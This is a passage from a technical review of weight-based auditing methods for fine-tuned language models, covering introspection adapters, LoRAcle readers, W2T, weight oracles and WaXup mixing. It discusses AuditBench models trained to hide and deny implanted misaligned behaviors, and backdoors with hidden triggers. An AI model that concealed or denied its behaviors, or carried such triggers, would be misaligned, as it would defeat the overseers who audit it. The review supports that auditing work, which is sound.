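Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters), using the same training settings for each and leaving out DPO. On held-out behaviors from the training categories, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. The larger models were no better at reporting their behaviors unaided, so the gain comes from the training working better on larger models.

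The broader set of behaviors is harder than DIT's tests and leaves more room for larger models to improve. Shenoy and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the advantage of larger models as a main finding.

The experiment does not show why size helps. A larger model may represent its own behavior more clearly, or it may be better at putting a behavior into words. It may also learn the implanted behaviors more reliably, which would make its labels more accurate. Models in the training set displayed their intended behaviors at very different rates.

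### More categories

Shenoy and colleagues came closest to testing Goel's hypothesis when they trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories, leaving out sandbagging. Some categories may be more useful than others, so for each number below seven they trained seven adapters on different combinations and averaged the results.

On held-out behaviors from the training distribution, the verbalization rate rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

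The first increase is large, but much of it probably comes from training on more of the categories in the test, not from a better general ability to describe weight differences. Goel's single-category adapters did very well on new models of the same kind, so 20.5% would be surprisingly low for an adapter tested only on the category it had trained on. The researchers probably tested every adapter on held-out models from all seven categories. If so, most of the test covered kinds of behavior that a one-category adapter had not trained on, whereas a seven-category adapter had trained on all of them.

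The quirk and backdoor categories also share many behaviors. Unless the researchers held out the same behaviors from both, an adapter's training could have included a "held-out" quirk as the hidden behavior of a backdoored model. This would inflate the rates on familiar categories but would not affect the AuditBench results.

The AuditBench result is better evidence of generalization because its behaviors are outside the training set. The fivefold improvement is useful, but 90% of answers still fail to identify the behavior. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that adding categories may have limited value for unfamiliar behaviors, at least at this model size. They also found no consistent benefit beyond six categories in their other experiments. A seven-category adapter did better than a six-category one on some unfamiliar models and worse on others.

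Adding categories usually also adds training models, so the improvement could come from quantity instead of variety. The experiment with fewer behaviors per category makes this less likely. The Llama adapter kept its AuditBench performance with 40% of the full set, about 270 models, as long as all eight categories remained. By comparison, DIT's hidden-topic adapter kept improving until it had been trained on about 1,200 models of a single kind, although the two tests measure success differently.

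The same result suggests a way to use compute more efficiently. Building hundreds of labeled models and training the adapter in two stages takes a lot of compute, especially with a 70-billion-parameter base model. If 40 examples of a behavior category are nearly as useful as 100, developers could use fewer examples per category and cover more categories. Once the adapter is trained, applying it to another model fine-tuned from the same base takes little compute.

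The results on familiar categories may matter more than those on AuditBench to a developer worried about a particular kind of failure. Shenoy and colleagues suggest including that kind of failure in the training set, so that the adapter can recognize related behaviors it has not seen. The developer has to anticipate the category, but not the exact behavior.

### When a harmless category makes reports worse

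The choice of categories can matter as much as their number. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters for Llama 3.3 70B, leaving a different one of the eight categories out of each training set, and tested them on AuditBench without DPO. On the AuditBench models with misaligned behaviors, the verbalization rate averaged 40.5% without benign roleplay in the training set and 25.6% with it.

The researchers hypothesize that training on the benign models biases the adapter toward describing behavior as harmless. Each of these models has a label describing some form of helpfulness. An adapter trained on 100 of them can lower its loss by learning that certain kinds of weight difference call for a harmless description, even before it can identify the specific behavior. If a misaligned model has a similar weight difference, the adapter is then more likely to describe it as harmless.

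The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Only one of the eight possible combinations leaves out benign roleplay, so the 40.5% comes from a single adapter. The researchers warn that much of the difference between these adapters is ordinary variation between training runs, though they consider some of the differences quite large. Repeating the training several times with and without the benign models would show how much of the 15-point gap remains.

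The higher rate isn't necessarily better for auditing a model of unknown origin. An adapter trained mostly on odd or harmful behaviors may be more likely to report harm in any model, which helps on a test where every model has a problem. To decide whether to include the benign models in training, an auditor would also need to know how often each adapter reports harm in a harmless model.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest two changes that might avoid this trade-off. One is to use many more categories with fewer models in each, so that no single type of label becomes a default. The other is to mix harmful and harmless behaviors within each category, so that recognizing the category no longer reveals whether the behavior is harmful.

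## How can a separate network read the weights directly?

DIT and the introspection adapter both have the fine-tuned model describe its own weight changes. A weight-reading model is a separate network that takes the weight difference as input and never runs the fine-tuned model. An auditor who uses one doesn't have to rely on answers from the fine-tuned model, which someone may have trained to deny what it does.

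Goel and colleagues avoided this design because it requires feeding a weight difference into a network. That is difficult because even a small LoRA adapter for a large model contains millions of numbers, and because LoRA can store the same change in many different ways.

### One change, many pairs of matrices

Only the product BA of a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices affects the model. These two pairs look different and have the same product:

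```
    B            A             BA

[ 1  0 ]     [ 4   0 ]      [ 4  0 ]
[ 0  1 ]  ×  [ 0   3 ]  =   [ 0  3 ]

[ 1  1 ]     [ 4  -3 ]      [ 4  0 ]
[ 0  1 ]  ×  [ 0   3 ]  =   [ 0  3 ]
```

There are infinitely many more. For example, the product BA stays the same if we put any number g in the top right corner of B and −3g in the top right corner of A. In general, for any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged, because G and its inverse cancel.

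A network that reads the raw entries of B and A would have to learn that all these pairs are equivalent. The problem comes up in practice because A starts out random, so two runs that learn nearly the same change usually end with quite different factors. Multiplying B and A together removes the ambiguity but undoes the compression.

### A standard form for each change

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, convert every pair to one standard form. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

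BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u, and a strength σ, called the singular value. An input along v comes out along u, scaled by σ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The example matrix has one component of strength 4 along the first coordinate and one of strength 3 along the second. The components depend only on the product BA, so they are the same for every equivalent pair.

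To avoid building the large product, Han's group first apply a QR decomposition to each thin matrix. This splits a matrix into Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. For the second pair in the example, the steps are:

```
B  = Q_B × R_B     [ 1  1 ]     [ 1  0 ]     [ 1  1 ]
                   [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0  1 ]  ×  [ 0  1 ]

Aᵀ = Q_A × R_A     [  4  0 ]     [  0.8  0.6 ]     [ 5  -1.8 ]
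                   [ -3  3 ]  =  [ -0.6  0.8 ]  ×  [ 0   2.4 ]

M  = R_B × R_Aᵀ    [  3.2  2.4 ]
                   [ -1.8  2.4 ]
```

The product BA equals Q_B M Q_Aᵀ. The Q matrices change directions but not lengths, so the small matrix M has the same singular values as BA. Here the rows of M are perpendicular, so their lengths, 4 and 3, are its singular values. Multiplying M's output directions by Q_B and its input directions by Q_A gives (1, 0) for the component of strength 4 and (0, 1) for the component of strength 3. For the first pair, M is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3, and the components are the same.

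In a real adapter, M is only an r × r matrix, however large the model is. In Han and colleagues' comparison, the median time fell from 73 milliseconds for a direct SVD to 0.8 milliseconds.

The SVD is still slightly ambiguous, because reversing the signs of both u and v doesn't change their product, and many sets of directions are valid when two singular values are equal. The group use a fixed convention for signs and ordering so the same adapter always gives the same result.

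### What W2T predicts

W2T turns each component into a token and feeds the tokens to a small transformer, which combines the components of each matrix and then compares the matrices. It outputs a prediction in a fixed format, such as a test score or a yes or no for each attribute on a list, rather than a written description.

In one test, Han and colleagues trained 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, each on pictures of one celebrity. From the weights alone, W2T predicted 40 attributes of the person, such as gray hair, with an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two ordinary networks that took the raw factors as input reached 0.52 and 0.61. When the researchers removed the standard form from W2T, its performance dropped close to that of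 the two ordinary networks.

GLNet, an earlier network whose layers give the same result for all equivalent pairs, also reached 0.90, so handling the ambiguity seems to matter more than the method used.

The results on language models were mixed. Han's group trained 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on a science quiz, varying the training settings, and W2T predicted each adapter's quiz accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average. It was much worse at identifying an adapter's training data. For 20,000 adapters each trained on a single short text, it predicted the emotions expressed in the text with an AUROC of only 0.61. One text is very little training data, so this test may understate how much information about the training data a larger fine-tune leaves in the weights.

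### From a LoRA to direction tokens

*LoRAcles*, by De Schamphelaere, Bauer, Nanda and Ong, uses a language model as the reader of the weights, because a network must already be able to use language to produce sentences. The model card *LoRAcle* gives the project's most detailed instructions, for a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model for programming. The card is the developer's own unreviewed account, and the paper's main readers use other base models, so some settings may differ from the paper's.

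The base model has 48 layers and represents each position in a text as a vector of 2,048 numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. The LoRAcle procedure looks for directions in this space that the fine-tuning made important.

For a matrix that takes its input from the residual stream, the program computes

G = Aᵀ(BᵀB)A

This equals (BA)ᵀ(BA), so it depends only on the product, not on how the product is factored. The eigenvectors of G are the input directions v from the SVD, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. The program keeps the 16 strongest directions and scales each one by its singular value to produce the direction tokens. Both pairs in the earlier example would give the tokens (4, 0) and (0, 3).

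Each layer supplies seven sets of directions. Five sets contain input directions, from the query, key and value matrices of the attention step and the two matrices that start the feed-forward step. The other two contain output directions, from the matrices that write each step's results back into the residual stream. With 16 directions per set and 48 layers, a LoRA becomes 5,376 vectors of 2,048 numbers each.

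This format leaves out half of every component, whereas W2T keeps both halves. For a value matrix, for example, the tokens encode which inputs the change responds to but not what it produces from them. The omitted directions belong to spaces internal to the attention and feed-forward steps, so the base model could not accept them as residual-stream vectors.

The feed-forward step in each layer of this model contains 128 subnetworks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Averaging the changes to all the experts would let them cancel, which according to the card weakens the signal about a hundredfold. The program instead adds the experts' G matrices. Opposite changes then reinforce each other because squaring removes the sign.

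### Injecting the tokens

The LoRAcle's prompt starts with a sentence explaining that the next block encodes a weight update. Sixteen groups of 336 question marks follow, one question mark for each direction token, and then the user's question. The question marks are placeholders. At the output of layer 1, which is the second layer because numbering starts at 0, the program changes the residual-stream vector h at each placeholder to

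h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the direction token, the double bars mean length, and α is a constant called the gain, equal to 1 in this version. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 3). The program shortens v to (0, 1), multiplies it by 5 and adds it, which gives (3, 9).

If v were (0, 300), the result would be the same. The singular value that the program built into the token's length therefore has no effect on what the LoRAcle receives. The order of the groups still shows which directions were strongest, but not by how much. This probably makes it harder for the LoRAcle to distinguish a large change to a model from a very slight one. The published code also does not fix the sign of v, so the same LoRA could produce a direction or its opposite depending on the numerical routine.

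The gain needs adjusting for some base models. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, passes the residual stream to its attention steps without rescaling it. According to the card for *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a LoRAcle for this model with a gain of 1 does equally well whether it gets the correct tokens or tokens from a different fine-tune, which means it isn't using them. A gain of 2 fixes this, and an earlier version with a gain of 8 reached similar results.

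The reader's accuracy also depends on how many directions it receives. The developer tested this with *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, a reader trained on up to 32 directions per set. Its average accuracy on AuditBench was 2.7% with one direction, 8.0% with eight, 10.1% with 32 and 11.3% with 48, then fell to 9.2% with 64. The developer had picked this version of the reader for its AuditBench results, so the absolute scores are somewhat optimistic. The trend suggests that useful information is spread over many weak directions, so a summary of only the strongest few would lose much of it.

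### Training the reader

An unmodified language model has never received direction tokens, so it can't be expected to interpret them. The developer trained a LoRA adapter of rank 256, with about 214 million trainable parameters, and kept the base model frozen. Each training step injects the direction tokens of one fine-tuned model, adds a question about that model, and raises the probability of the correct answer. The loss is the same as in DIT, but the weight difference enters through the residual stream instead of changing the answering network's weights.

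The LoRAcle uses the same base model as the fine-tuned models it describes. It therefore has less to learn, because the direction tokens are in the coordinates that this model already uses internally. As with DIT, each base model needs its own reader, because a reader cannot interpret tokens from a different base model.

### Documents as training data

DIT and the introspection adapter both depend on behaviors that researchers invented and implanted. *LoRAcles* uses a self-supervised method, in which the correct answers come from the training data. It fine-tunes a LoRA on a small set of documents of the kind used to pre-train language models, then trains the LoRAcle to read the LoRA's weights and answer questions about those documents.

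If a LoRA is trained on documents about the restoration of a lighthouse, the question might be what the weights contain, and the answer would describe the restoration. Nobody has to think of a behavior, write a thousand demonstrations of it or check that the model learned it. For the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle, each LoRA took only 16 training steps. The developer made 27,500 LoRAs and used about 13,400.

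Data that is easy to produce allows a much larger training set. The group trained LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B and found that performance improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 LoRAs. That is about 20 times as many weight differences as DIT used for a single adapter and nearly 150 times as many as the introspection adapter was trained on, although those two sets contained stronger and more deliberate changes. They add that the method may need refinement to scale further.

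Accuracy can improve smoothly but slowly as the number of LoRAs grows. One of the project's model cards describes a series of Qwen3-14B readers in which increasing the number of LoRAs from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the average share of correct answers across four test sets only from 12.4% to 13.6%. If the larger training runs bring similar gains, adding LoRAs alone will not make these readers reliable.

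A LoRAcle trains on questions about the contents of documents, but the test sets include quite different tasks. The group reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench and some success at naming hidden triggers and describing full-parameter fine-tunes. Learning to recognize subject matter in the weights apparently also helps a LoRAcle recognize behaviors.

The data also has a weakness that data from implanted behaviors mostly lacks. A brief fine-tune on a few documents probably teaches the model their subject and style but not every name and date. If the training answer includes a detail that the LoRA never learned, the LoRAcle can lower its loss only by guessing. The *LoRAcle* card describes errors that fit this explanation. Its reader usually gets the subject and tone right but may attach the wrong name to an event. Nobody has shown that the training data causes these errors, or the invented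 reports that *LoRAcles* acknowledges as a general problem.

### Random and swapped tokens

A fluent answer is weak evidence that a LoRAcle has used the weights, because many documents are about predictable things and a language model can sound convincing without any information about the specific case. The Qwen3-Coder version's developer therefore measured how well it predicted the correct answers for 181 held-out LoRAs when it received each LoRA's own tokens, random tokens, or another LoRA's tokens. The last column converts the average loss into a typical probability for each token of the correct answer.

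| Injected tokens | Loss per answer token | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the LoRA in question | 1.80 | 17% |
| Random | 2.49 | 8% |
| From another LoRA | 2.68 | 7% |

The correct tokens make each token of the answer about twice as likely as random ones do. The question and the answer are the same in all three conditions, so this difference must come from the injected vectors. Tokens from another LoRA make the answer even less likely than random ones do, presumably because they make the LoRAcle more likely to answer about the wrong subject.

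Swapping in tokens from another LoRA is a more informative control than using random vectors. The LoRAcle never saw random vectors in training, so some of the extra loss they cause may come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. Tokens from another LoRA look like normal input but contain information about the wrong LoRA.

The test measures the probability of a prepared answer, not the accuracy of the descriptions that the LoRAcle writes itself. A network that identified only the general subject could do well, because the subject makes many of the words in the answer more likely. The held-out LoRAs also come from the same collection as the training LoRAs, so the test doesn't measure how well the LoRAcle reads LoRAs from other sources.

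### When a learned encoder fails

The swapped-input control can also show that a reader does not work. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole skill documents from LoRA weights. A skill document contains written instructions for a class of tasks, such as reviewing code. They used an existing network to convert each document into a LoRA for Qwen3-8B.

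One approach used an encoder trained to compress the adapter's weights into a few artificial input vectors for a writer model. The writer also received keywords and similar instructions that other methods had extracted from the same weights. Its documents stated 22.7% of the original's key instructions when the encoder was given the correct adapter and 22.5% when it was given another skill's adapter, so the writer's success evidently came entirely from the accompanying text.

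Swadha and colleagues tried five versions of this encoder. With the most complete version, the loss on the correct document was only 0.001 per token lower when the encoder was given the right adapter than when it was given a wrong one. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, that is one or two bits of information. The best of the five versions had a difference of 0.006, or about nine bits, which is still less than the 13.4 bits needed to pick one skill out of the 11,000 in the training set. The corresponding difference for the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle is 0.87 per token, though its answers are different texts about different kinds of adapter.

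The weights contained the missing information. A different encoder, which only had to match an adapter to a document, picked the correct document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. The researchers also extracted informative keywords from each adapter by subtracting what the adapters had in common, which was most of each one, and looking up which words in the model's vocabulary the remaining output directions favored. Of the top 40 words for an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document and 11% in the other test documents.

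The hard part is therefore turning the weights into sentences. The failed encoder had to learn to compress millions of weights into a few vectors from about 11,000 examples. When the researchers trained it on just eight skills, it learned to use the adapter, so the design can carry information in principle. A LoRAcle skips this compression and receives thousands of vectors that are already in its own coordinates. That may be why it succeeds, but nobody has compared the two designs on the same adapters.

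Swadha and colleagues had more success with a method similar to DIT. They attached the skill adapter to its base model and trained one small adapter on top to write the document. With no other text as input, the combined model's output included 38.7% of the key instructions, compared with 1.5% when they used another skill's adapter. This doesn't show that running the model works better in general, because the network that made these adapters had learned to store the text of the documents in them. The same method recovered just 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters that had learned only from answers shaped by a skill. Most implanted behaviors are closer to this second kind of adapter.

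### Reading a network without its base model

All of these methods read a change to a known base model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) try to read a network's complete weights without a base model for comparison. Their targets are tiny one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the token embeddings. Each learns an arbitrary mapping from four-token sequences to ten classes. The reader is Qwen2.5-3B, which receives every row of every weight matrix as a separate input vector, labeled with the matrix it came from.

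To test whether a language model can use raw weights at all, the researchers first trained it to calculate the small network's output. It learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector, but when it had to calculate the whole feed-forward step at once, its accuracy stopped at 45%, almost exactly the accuracy of a shortcut that ignores that step's weights. The researchers then gave the language model only the multiplications, five for each run of the small network, and had ordinary code do the rest, which raised accuracy to 99% on networks it had not seen. The language model could read the weights but could not chain several calculations internally.

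For the main experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether the network has dead neurons (units that never respond) or unusually concentrated weights. The networks used for training had harmless defects but no backdoors (where a particular token forces a particular class). The researchers tested the oracle on 50 clean networks and 50 with a backdoor, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

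The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to leave faint traces. Within the mixture, a formula based on a few weight statistics did slightly better than the oracle on the standard backdoor (0.93 against 0.89) but fell below chance on the faintest. The oracle stayed between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four kinds. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks.

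The oracle is still far from describing what fine-tuning taught a large model. It picks short answers from a fixed vocabulary, and it answers questions about properties of the weights rather than about what the network has learned. It doesn't receive the token embeddings, so it could not name a trigger token even after detecting a backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether a small classifier without language ability would do as well.

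The targets are about two million times smaller than Qwen3-4B, and the number of input vectors grows with the network. Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to require too much computation for networks with more than a few million weights, unless the vectors can be compressed. A LoRAcle can compress its input because a LoRA change has low rank by design, so a few directions describe most of each matrix. The full weights of a trained model are not guaranteed to have low rank, and the researchers have not tested whether compression would preserve signs of a backdoor.

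## Do the descriptions survive a change in how the model was fine-tuned?

Each of these methods learns from weight differences that researchers produced with a narrow range of fine-tuning setups. Goel and colleagues, for instance, made every hidden-topic change in their training set with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the same learning rate and 270 examples. A model from another source may have been fine-tuned with a higher rank, a different learning rate or no LoRA at all. Even if its behavior is familiar, the weight changes that encode it may look different.

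### Higher ranks and full-parameter changes

Goel and colleagues took the DIT adapters they had trained on rank-1 changes and tested them on hidden-topic models with ranks up to 64 and on full-parameter changes, made without LoRA. The scores are averages over 100 held-out topics, on the same 1-to-5 scale as before.

| Tested change | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Rank 2 | 4.54 | 4.80 |
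| Rank 4 | 4.77 | 4.83 |
| Rank 8 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Rank 16 | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Rank 32 | 4.74 | 4.82 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Full-parameter | 2.75 | 4.58 |

The adapter's rank makes almost no difference. This may not be a demanding test, because a rank-64 adapter can change the weights in up to 64 directions, but learning one topic from 270 examples probably doesn't require many of them. Goel and colleagues also divided each adapter's output by its rank, which kept the change from growing just because the matrices were wider.

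The Gemma adapter's descriptions get only slightly worse on full-parameter changes, but the Qwen adapter fails on many models. The Qwen adapter got the top grade for 31 of the 100 Qwen models and the bottom grade for 43, so it usually either named the topic or missed it completely.

The full-parameter Qwen models had learned their topics. When Goel and colleagues sent them 20 ordinary questions with the secret code, another language model could guess the topic from the replies almost as well as it could for the rank-1 models (4.53 against 4.73). But when the researchers asked about the topic directly, again with the code and without the DIT adapter, the full-parameter models scored only 1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 models. Full-parameter training apparently had less influence on how the models answer questions about themselves, which is the kind of question the adapter relies on.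 The corresponding drop for Gemma was smaller, from 4.09 to 3.26.

The full-parameter runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate for the LoRA runs. Rates for the two kinds of training aren't directly comparable, but the Qwen models may have changed too little for the adapter to describe. Goel and colleagues also tried larger DIT adapters, but scores on full-parameter changes rose only slightly from rank 1 to rank 16, then stopped rising.

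Another possible cause is the form of the weight change. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions. A DIT adapter trained only on low-rank changes could depend on features that full-parameter changes lack. If so, the dependence can't be very strong in general, since the Gemma adapter still scored 4.58.

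### Weight readers and full-parameter changes

A LoRAcle has a more basic difficulty, because its input format assumes a low-rank change. The developer's instructions in *LoRAcle* are therefore to reduce a full-parameter change to the 16 strongest SVD components of each matrix, then treat the result like a LoRA.

How much this discards depends on how evenly the change is spread across its components. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix can have up to 2,048 of them. If all were equally strong, the top 16 would contain less than 1% of the change, measured by the sum of squared entries, but if their strengths fell off steeply, the top 16 could contain nearly all of it.

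*LoRAcles* reports that its readers can describe "some learned behaviors" from full-parameter weights. This shows transfer, at least for readers trained only on LoRAs, such as the one in the developer's instructions, but the word "some" suggests that the readers miss many behaviors. To compare the two kinds of fine-tuning, the project also built full-parameter versions of some of its LoRA test models, which cds-jb published on Hugging Face as *Qwen3-14B Full-FT Subliminal & Taboo Organisms*. Because both models in a pair are meant to have the same behavior, a difference in the reader's accuracy is more likely to come from the fine-tuning method.

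Mixed ranks also caused problems in training one LoRAcle. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes training the Qwen3-14B reader that accepts up to 32 directions per set on 25,000 LoRAs with random ranks between 1 and 32. In a first version, the LoRAs had the usual scaling constant α/r, which is 32 times smaller at rank 32 than at rank 1. That reader did no better with the right LoRA's tokens than with another LoRA's. With α/√r, the constant shrinks less than sixfold over the same range, and the reader came to do better with the right LoRA's tokens, by 0.49 per answer token after 3,100 training steps.

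The developer attributes the first version's failure to direction tokens that varied too much in size. This seems incomplete, because the reader rescales every token before using it. The constant also affects how strongly a LoRA trains, so the high-rank LoRAs in the first version may have learned less. Either way, a seemingly minor fine-tuning setting determined whether the reader worked.

### Making new training models by averaging old ones

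A training set with more varied fine-tuned models should help, but fine-tuning each additional model takes compute. In *WaXup*, a Google DeepMind paper, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) create additional models without fine-tuning by averaging the weights of existing ones.

They began with a problem in the ordinary method. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-14B on 520 models from the training set that Shenoy and colleagues had built for their introspection adapter. Within 300 steps, it had been trained on each model about 18 times, with different questions, and its training loss had fallen below 0.01, which means it gave each token of the correct description a probability of about 99%. Its score on AuditBench peaked around the same time, then declined slightly. The adapter had evidently started to memorize which description belonged to which model.

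WaXup is based on mixup, a technique from image recognition that trains a classifier on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. Here the blend combines two weight differences:

δ = λδ₁ + (1 − λ)δ₂

where λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. This relies on earlier findings that models fine-tuned from the same base model can often be averaged, and that the average then behaves somewhat like both.

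Suppose one model's hidden topic is chess, the other's is beekeeping, and λ is 0.25. Take a base weight of 1 that chess training raised by 0.4 and beekeeping training lowered by 0.2. The mixed change is 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.75 · (−0.2) = −0.05, so the mixed model's weight is 0.95. The program does the same for every other weight, attaches the adapter and asks the usual question about the topic. The loss is

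ℓ = 0.25 · ℓ(chess) + 0.75 · ℓ(beekeeping)

For simplicity, let each label be a single token. If the adapter makes the model answer "chess" with probability 0.25 and "beekeeping" with probability 0.75, the loss is 0.56, the lowest possible. If the probabilities are instead 0.01 and 0.99, the loss is 1.16. The adapter therefore does best if it detects both topics and their proportions. It can hardly memorize the answers, because 4,660 models make almost 11 million pairs and λ also varies.

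The average of two different rank-1 weight changes usually has rank 2, so the adapter also trains on ranks that the original set doesn't contain.

Most mixes are more lopsided than this example. For the hidden topics, Boëlle and colleagues mixed half of the training batches and drew λ from a distribution that favors values near 0 and 1. In one of their two settings, about two thirds of the draws are within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

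The weighted loss worked less well for the models used in the AuditBench experiment, perhaps because their labels are full sentences about complex behaviors. The researchers instead fixed λ at 0.5 for these models and had a language model merge the two descriptions. For example, one model uses metaphors of frozen lakes and motionless statues, and another mentions people whose surnames start with M. The label for their average is a single sentence covering both habits. The researchers only merged models within a category, because each category has its own questions, and got 16,778 new labels from the 520 models. The merged model gets a hint in training that it has two behaviors, but not in testing.

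Labels for averaged weight changes are less reliable than the original labels. Averaging halves both changes, and a behavior that depends on a precise trigger may disappear at half strength. The merged label would then include something the model no longer does.

### Results on hidden topics and language tasks

For the hidden topics, Boëlle and colleagues trained adapters for Gemma 3 1B on rank-1 changes and tested them on ranks from 1 to 64. Without mixing, the average score over ten training runs was 4.73 at rank 1 and 4.57 to 4.64 at the higher ranks. With WaXup, it was 4.76 at rank 1 and 4.66 to 4.69 at the higher ranks. The gain at rank 1 is within the uncertainty of the averages, and the largest gain is 0.10. Scores were already high without mixing, which left little room for improvement. These scores aren't comparable with the 4.14 that Goel and colleagues reported for the same base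 model, because the training runs and the judge were different.

The second test uses 987 language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi or finding the largest number in each of several lists. The researchers remove the task description from the fine-tuning prompts, so each model has to learn its task from examples. The adapter then has to answer "What task have you been finetuned on?"

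For 897 of the tasks, the researchers fine-tuned one model and used it to train the adapter. For the other 90, they split each task's data in half and fine-tuned a model on each half, using one model for training and the other for testing. The test models and their data are new, but the adapter has already trained on the correct description of every test task. It can succeed by matching a new model to a similar one from training and repeating that model's label. The test measures whether the adapter recognizes a task after a different fine-tuning run, but it doesn't measure how well the adapter describes tasks it didn't train on.

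Boëlle and colleagues compared WaXup with two simpler ways of varying the training models. One adds random noise to each entry of the weight difference in proportion to that entry's size, so at a noise level of 0.1, an entry of 0.5 typically shifts by about 0.05. The other multiplies the whole weight difference by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. Both leave the label unchanged. The table gives the average grades for Gemma 3 1B adapters trained on rank-16 changes.

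| Variation in training | Tested on rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Noise, level 0.01 | 4.50 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Noise, level 0.1 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| Random scaling | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| WaXup | 4.82 | 4.87 | 4.89 |

The unmixed adapter does equally well at all three ranks, so changing the rank caused no loss for WaXup to repair. WaXup here improves scores generally, including at the rank used in training. The gains are larger for Gemma 3 4B, about 0.3 at each rank, and its starting scores are lower, between 4.30 and 4.42.

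Noise does not help much. Boëlle and colleagues describe random scaling as only slightly better than no variation, but at ranks 16 and 64 it provides more than half of WaXup's gain. On familiar tasks, much of the benefit may therefore come from training on each change at different strengths, and mixing also varies the strength.

The rank of the training models mattered more than the rank of the test models. Without mixing, adapters trained on rank-1 changes scored between 3.87 and 3.95 on this test, even on other rank-1 changes, whereas those trained on rank-64 changes scored between 4.53 and 4.62. WaXup improved both groups' scores by 0.2 to 0.3.

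The researchers also changed the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the fine-tuning data) for the test models, and both changes lowered the scores. As they added training models, adapters with WaXup recovered faster than those without it. When they changed rank and learning rate together, WaXup had this advantage at two and five times the usual learning rate, but at 0.7 times the two methods improved at a similar pace.

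### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a harder test because, unlike the training models, its models have unfamiliar behaviors, have been trained to deny them, and have LoRA ranks of 64 and 128 instead of 16. A higher score therefore may not come from better handling of the fine-tuning procedure alone.

When merged models made up 75% of the training examples, the best verbalization rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than without mixing, averaged over six training runs. Boëlle and colleagues report this as a 31% relative gain, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. Training with 25% or 50% merged models helped less. WaXup requires no new fine-tuned models, but getting its full benefit takes a longer training run because its adapter keeps improving long after the ordinary one has peaked.

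The comparison scores each method at the point in training where it did best on AuditBench itself, so both rates are somewhat optimistic. This probably favors the ordinary method, because an auditor without the test results wouldn't know to stop that method's training early.

The gain depends on how the AuditBench models learned their behaviors. Some learned from example conversations and others from synthetic documents. A second stage taught them to deny these behaviors, either by supervised fine-tuning or by Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on separate examples of desirable and undesirable answers.

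| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to deny it | Gain from WaXup (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 5.1 |
| Conversations | KTO | 7.3 |
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 |
| Documents | KTO | 0.36 |

The largest gain is on models that learned from conversations and then went through KTO, so KTO alone isn't the obstacle. The ordinary adapter barely does better than no adapter on models that combine documents and KTO. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models are too far from anything in the training set, in which case averaging the training models can't help much either.

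Random scaling prevented the late decline on AuditBench but did not raise the peak. This is the best evidence that combining behaviors has a benefit beyond that of varying the strength of a change. Merging gives the model a new label that the adapter must produce from two sources, whereas scaling leaves the label unchanged.

Mixing can only recombine behaviors and procedures already in the training set. Boëlle and colleagues expect that larger changes in procedure, such as a move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, will remain difficult. They suggest adding models fine-tuned in more varied ways to the set before mixing.

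## Do the methods recognize kinds of behavior absent from their training?

DIT adapters do not recognize kinds of behavior absent from their training. Goel and colleagues tested their hidden-topic adapter on the news models and their headline adapter on the hidden-topic models. The table gives the average grades on the usual 1-to-5 scale.

| Base model | Adapter | Hidden-topic models | News models |
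|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hidden-topic | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Headline | 1.22 | 4.22 |
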